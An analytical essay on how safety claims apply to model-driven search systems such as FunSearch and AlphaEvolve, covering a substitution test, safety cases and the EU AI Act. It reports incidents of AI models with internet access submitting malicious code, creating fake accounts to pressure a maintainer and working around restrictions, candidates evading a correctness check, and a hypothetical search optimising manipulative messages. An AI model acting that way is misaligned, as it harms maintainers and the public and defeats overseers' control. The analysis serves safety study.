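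The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean version, which settles whether the proof is correct but not how the system found it. The same proof could have come from one long call, a search over many attempts or a team of agents, with or without changes to the weights. Without an account of the method and an ablation, we can't tell from either result whether agency or learning was necessary. The Unique Games proof does bear on Smith's conclusion. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only remix what they have absorbed, unless "remixing" is defined broadly enough to include most of mathematics.

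### What models did with internet access

A model's environment determines what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had live internet access and no cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

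A model in AlphaEvolve's position could not have done these things directly, because it has no browser or accounts and the controller uses only its edits to the marked code. The incidents therefore do not show that such a model is dangerous in that position. They involved different tasks and tools, and a model that attacks a website when asked to test security may still write a better packing rule without doing anything harmful.

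But a model's clean record inside the loop is weak evidence of good character, because the loop gives it so few opportunities to misbehave. The same model might behave badly if it had a browser. Even inside the loop, it can write code that attempts something the user did not ask for, as Peng and colleagues' agents did when they looked for hidden data. People never read most of the candidates in a search, so evidence of such attempts would mainly be in the discarded programs and the sandbox's log of blocked actions.

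## To which part of the system does each safety claim belong?

If a search loop has run without causing harm, that is only weak evidence that the model inside it is safe, yet people discussing AI safety often make this kind of inference between a system and its parts. One common argument is that the gravest dangers require generality, capability and agency together, that a system like FunSearch or AlphaEvolve lacks at least one of these, and that it is therefore safe, or at least safer than a system with all three.

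### Three versions of the argument

In his version, in Keep the Future Human, Aguirre grades risk by how many of the three properties a system has. He considers systems with only one the least problematic, and gives the example of an auction-bidding bot that is only autonomous. He considers systems with two more useful and riskier, and says they need major efforts to manage. He would keep only systems with all three off limits. The executive summary also proposes that developers who combine all three face strict liability for harm, while developers of more limited systems get some protection from that liability.

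Such a rule has to specify what counts as one system. The composite systems that Aguirre recommends are more general and capable than any of their components. If a court examined the components one by one, a company could escape strict liability by dividing a dangerous system into harmless-looking pieces. Aguirre's answer is to demand strict control of the whole system. If a system acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee that limits its actions, meaning a numerical probability for some event and a reason to believe that number.

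*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. One of the services is developing new services, and agents are among the products. Drexler's sketch of an automated engineering-design system came four years before FunSearch and looks much like it. The system's core repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them, and a shared library keeps earlier results for reuse. Drexler points out that no component has the task of optimising its own structure or the state of the world.

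He writes, however, that combinations of services could implement complex agents, and that some arrangements of stable components could behave in unexpected and problematic ways. He thinks developers can avoid such arrangements more easily than they could confine a self-modifying agent. His argument that such systems are safer therefore depends on how people connect the components as well as on what each component does.

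*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concentrates on agency. It warns that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. It proposes "Scientist AI" instead, a non-agentic system that would help researchers and could also act as a guardrail against AI agents. The paper calls Scientist AI a "core building block", so what people build with it also matters. If it serves as a guardrail for an agent, the combined system still contains an agent. People could also use it as the proposer in a search loop, and by Kenton and colleagues' test the loop would still adapt to whatever its evaluator rewards.

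### When a property carries over

We can't conclude that a search pursues no goal just because its frozen model, which is only one part of it, pursues none. In FunSearch, the loop around the model responds to a new evaluator, though the model itself hardly does.

Inferring from the whole system to one of its parts is just as unreliable. An AlphaEvolve run is narrow, but Gemini is general and can do other work outside the loop. A record set by the whole system also doesn't show that the model could have set it alone.

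But some inferences of this kind are valid. If no component can open a network connection, the whole system cannot open one, because it could do so only through a component. Drexler gives the similar example that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, no matter how the components encode their messages. Adaptation is different because it can arise from how a frozen model is connected to a store of scored programs.

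Before applying a safety claim about the parts to the whole system, one should therefore ask whether the system could get the dangerous property only from a part that already has it. The parts include people, since the output of a program without network access can still reach the internet if a user pastes it into an email.

### Six claims and their evidence

When people call a system like AlphaEvolve safe, they may mean any of six things:

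| Claim | What it depends on | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | evaluator | a proof or exact check, repeated with separate code |
| It cannot act on the world during the search | execution environment | the permissions in force, attempts to break out, logs of blocked actions |
| It does only this task | evaluator and editable code | a list of what candidates can change and what raises the score |
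| It has no aims of its own | model and loop, separately | for the model, its behaviour with other prompts and tools; for the loop, the controller's code and its response to a new evaluator |
| Its abilities are limited | the whole system, at a stated budget | runs of the complete system at that budget |
| Its effects are bounded | deployment | what the artefact controls, on what scale, and who can withdraw it |

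In conversation, "it" may refer to Gemini in one of these claims and to AlphaEvolve in the next. Evidence for one claim usually gives little support to the others. For example, whether AlphaEvolve ran in a sandbox does not affect whether the Lean proof of the Kakeya construction is valid.

### The substitution test

One can find out what a safety claim depends on by replacing one component at a time and checking whether the claim still holds. This is similar to an ablation, but it checks whether a safety claim fails rather than how far a score falls. The replacement should be realistic, such as a new version of the model, a faster but cruder evaluator, or wider permissions. It can also be hostile if the claim is supposed to hold against an attacker.

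For FunSearch's search in eight dimensions, the test gives these results:

| Component | Replacement | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codey | a model trained to sabotage its users | the claim that the model has no harmful aims | the validity of the set; the isolation of candidates, if the sandbox holds |
| Check for forbidden trios | no check | validity, since every program now "finds" all 6,561 vectors | the isolation of candidates; the harmlessness of a list |
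| Sandbox | an ordinary user account with internet access | isolation, and perhaps validity, since a candidate could alter the checking code | the model's lack of harmful aims, if it had none before |
| One run | 140 runs | a claim that the system cannot find 512 vectors | validity and isolation |
| Publishing the list of vectors | running the evolved program on an unprotected computer | the claim that effects are bounded | the validity of the list |

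The row on the number of runs shows why a claim about what a system can or cannot do needs to specify how many runs it gets. Four of the 140 FunSearch runs found a set of 512, so about 97% of single runs failed. If runs succeed independently at that rate, about 98% of batches of 140 would include at least one success.

The table of six claims listed only the evaluator under correctness. The sandbox row corrects this, because an evaluator that a candidate program can rewrite guarantees nothing. Rechecking the finished set on a separate machine removes the dependence on the sandbox, and takes almost no effort for a list of 512 vectors.

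The cap set run is about as safe as a search can be, partly because it is narrow, but also because its validity check is exact and the list it produces can't do anything by itself. Another run could be just as narrow and have neither of these advantages.

### A scheduling rule with and without its filter

Calling Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines "correct" can mean either that it gives every job a machine able to run it or that the fleet wastes less capacity than before.

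If the simulator had replayed workloads from a very different fleet, AlphaEvolve would have returned a formula suited to those workloads, and the claim about waste might fail. Every job would still fit, because Borg removes unsuitable machines before the formula ranks the rest. Without that filter, a job could be sent to a machine that cannot run it, even with the original formula, evaluator and model. If only machines C and D from the earlier example were free, the formula would rank D above C, although D has too few CPUs for the job.

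The claim about fit therefore belongs to deployment, and the claim about waste belongs first to the evaluator and then to measurements on the real fleet. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Safety-III* (2026), uses a gun to illustrate this kind of dependence. A gun can fire just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert, pointed away from oneself.

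Replacing Gemini with a model that had harmful aims would make little difference here. The deployed formula contains no language model, and engineers can read its four terms. Such a model could still search for a formula that does well in the simulator but badly in some rare situation, but it would have to hide that flaw in a few symbols, which is much harder than hiding it in a program of several hundred lines.

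The formula can only rank machines, which limits the kinds of effects it can have, but those effects are large in scale because it is used across Google's whole fleet. A fault that wasted an extra 0.7% of capacity would cancel the gain.

### A search for persuasive messages

A run could use the same model, controller and sandbox as AlphaEvolve but have each candidate program write a message inviting people to buy a subscription. The evaluator would send each message to 200 people and return the share who subscribe. To test 5,000 candidates, the search would send a million messages.

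The model and the controller are unchanged. The run works on one task, as a circle-packing run does, and its design is no more agentic. Anyone who argued only from a missing property would have to reach the same conclusion about both runs.

The table's isolation claim fails at the first evaluation. The sandbox still keeps the candidate program off the internet, but the evaluator sends the program's words to people, and the search can send all million messages before anybody at the company has read one. The claim that the system does only this task remains true, but it is not reassuring, because flattery, invented deadlines and threats are all ways of doing the task, and a high score does not show that a message is honest.

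It may not even show that the message is persuasive. If every message would convince half of its readers, chance alone would make the scores vary, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points for groups of 200. The best of 5,000 messages would score about 63%. The company would have to test the winner on new people, which means sending more messages.

Drexler analyses a closely related problem. Suppose an AI adviser's score depends on the results of its advice, and that ignored advice achieves nothing. The expected score of a piece of advice *m* is then

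S(m) = P(accepted | m) × V(m)

where V(m) is the value of following it. Honest advice worth 10 that half of clients accept scores 5. Exaggerated advice worth 6 that 95% accept scores 5.7, so the search keeps the exaggeration. Drexler's remedy is to score V(m) alone, the value of the result *if* the client follows the advice. Honest advice then wins by 10 to 6, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

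This remedy works for advice but would leave the persuasion run with nothing to optimise. Its evaluator counts every subscription the same, so V(m) is constant and only the chance of acceptance can be improved. The company would have to measure something else, such as how much the offer described in the message would save a typical customer. Drexler also expects competition to favour systems whose messages appeal to people over systems whose advice is good.

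If the company replaced the 200 people with a language model, the search would no longer contact anyone. But the model's reactions might differ from people's, and the winning message would still reach the public once the company used it. Aguirre lists personalised persuasion among the significant threats from AI that stays within his limits, so his framework accounts for the persuasion run, although the slogan version of his argument does not.

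### Why a test of the model alone can mislead

A company that wants to show its model cannot do something dangerous normally tests the model on its own. Inside an evolutionary search, the same model may succeed at a task it failed in testing, because the search loop stores partial progress.

Suppose that a task requires *k* improvements in a fixed order, and that one call has a probability *p* of making the next improvement. If the chances are independent, then

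chance that one answer makes all *k* improvements = pᵏ
average number of calls in a loop that saves each improvement = k/p

With k = 5 and p = 1/100, a single answer succeeds once in 10 billion attempts, while the loop needs about 500 calls. A tester who asked the model for the finished program 10,000 times would almost certainly see no success, and might report that the model lacks the ability. The calculation assumes an evaluator that recognises every improvement. If the evaluator recognises only the finished program, the loop has no partial progress to save and loses its advantage.

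How much evolution adds to the model varies widely. FunSearch found no full-size admissible set without it, but on several of Gideoni and colleagues' problems a strong model did about as well with independent samples as with evolution. So no fixed correction to the model's test score would be right for every task.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in its outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe. The outline includes a buffer for the improvement expected over one year from better prompting and scaffolding, the software built around a model. Once the gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new argument. This is sensible, but a buffer based on average gains may be far too small for a task on which somebody has a detailed evaluator. The developer should also test the model with the best evaluator that a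 capable user or attacker could be expected to write.

Tests of the model alone are still necessary, because the same weights can be used in many different systems. But these tests can overstate what a particular system does. For example, Gemini can write a phishing email, but a search that accepts only changes to a function for ranking machines provides no way to send it.

### Safety engineering and safety cases

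*System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on Leveson's work, quotes her principle that "safety is a system property, not a component property". In her view, accidents rarely come from a single component failing, and more often come from components interacting in ways their designers did not intend. In one of her hospital examples, a laboratory analyses a sample properly, but the patient may still be harmed because the result does not reach the doctor in a usable form.

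Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable. Engineers should therefore name those losses first, then look for the system states that could lead to them, which she calls hazards. The best remedy is a design in which the hazard cannot occur. For example, hospitals can use different connectors for oxygen lines and feeding tubes so that nobody can join one to the other. If that is impossible or too expensive, engineers try to make the hazard rarer, and as a last resort they limit the damage.

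Borg's filter resembles the different connectors because it makes a class of bad assignments impossible. A sandbox makes harmful actions during a search less likely, and being able to withdraw a faulty program limits the damage afterwards. The persuasion run has no equivalent of the connectors because it scores the same influence on people that makes it hazardous.

Safety cases are the usual way to set out such reasoning in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. It begins from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has four components, which for the cap set run might look like this:

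- Objective: the search must not damage other computers or lead anyone to publish a false result.
- Argument: candidates cannot leave the sandbox, and the final check is exact.
- Evidence: a log of blocked actions, and a second check of all pairs of vectors with different software.
- Scope: this sandbox, this skeleton and this checking code, with only the list of vectors leaving the system.

The scope has to state which changes the argument already covers and which require a new safety case. A developer could use the substitution test to list these changes. In the example, the argument does not rely on the model behaving well, so replacing Codey with another model would fall within the scope unless the new model was much better at escaping from sandboxes. Giving the candidate programs internet access would require a new case.

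Buhl and colleagues also describe four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause serious harm: the system is unable to, control measures prevent it, the system reliably refrains, or other AI systems have verified its safety. Inability corresponds to the claim about limited abilities, control to the claims about isolation and bounded effects, and reliable restraint to the claim about aims. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rest mainly on inability, an argument that will stop working as models improve. It may stop working sooner for a search system, because a new evaluator can raise the system's ability without changing the model.

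Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Aguirre wants published probabilities of failure, as in other safety-critical fields, but Leveson notes that the accuracy of such figures is controversial for complex, changing systems. An exact check makes the probability of an invalid cap set negligible, but nobody could give a well-supported figure for the chance of serious harm from the persuasion run.

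### What EU law attaches to models and to systems

The EU's AI Act also treats models separately from the systems that contain them. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only the risks of systems. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, a category that includes Gemini.

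The two sets of rules follow different timetables, which a further regulation changed in 2026:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

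Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement of the rules for models began in August. But most duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, partly because the standards companies would use to comply are late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one.

Under the substitution test, the duties for models apply to Gemini whatever a customer does with it, while the duties for systems depend on the use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software for sorting job applicants' CVs as high-risk. If AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking CVs, that use would call for scrutiny that a rule for planning warehouse routes might not. A short evolved formula may not count as an AI system at all, and the Commission has published guidelines on the definition.

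The persuasion run might fall under the ban on harmful AI-based manipulation and deception, depending on how its messages affect people. Replacing Gemini with another company's model would not change whether the ban applies, but replacing the evaluator could.

The ability that a model gains from a particular evaluator and budget is harder to assign to one part of the system. Google Cloud's customers run their own evaluators, so Google can test Gemini thoroughly and still not know which results a customer's evaluator scores highly. The customer knows this but has never tested the model, so the two companies would have to share what they know to assess that ability fully.

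### The objection from interactions

Assigning safety claims to components risks the mistake that Leveson warns against. She argues that analyzing a system's parts separately works only if the separation does not distort the property of interest and the interactions between the parts are simple and fully known. In the AI CUDA Engineer, a memory fault let candidates avoid the correctness check. Someone who examined the candidates and the written scoring rules separately could easily have missed that fault.

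Like single ablations, the substitution test can miss components that stand in for each other. Suppose a cap set run has a good sandbox and the team also rechecks the result on another machine. Removing either safeguard alone would not let an invalid set through, because the other would still prevent or catch it, but removing both could.

A partial solution is to assign each claim to every component it depends on. For the cap set run, correctness then belongs to the evaluator together with either the sandbox or an independent second check. Testers can also start with the pairs of components most likely to interfere with each other, such as those that share memory, files or a reviewer.

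Leveson presents systems theory as an addition to the study of components and says that engineers still need to understand how each part behaves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise notes that safety cases for advanced AI can involve analysis of both the components and the whole system. Only a test of the whole system can catch an interaction that nobody thought of, but a team that knows only that the whole system passed cannot tell which tests to repeat when it replaces the model.

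How well this answer works depends on the system. FunSearch's components exchange little besides program text and scores, so a careful team could list nearly all the ways they affect one another. Peng and colleagues' agents decide for themselves what to try, so no such list would be complete. Developers of such systems have to rely more on testing the whole system and monitoring it during use. Leveson recommends such monitoring for every system, to check that the assumptions behind the original analysis still hold.
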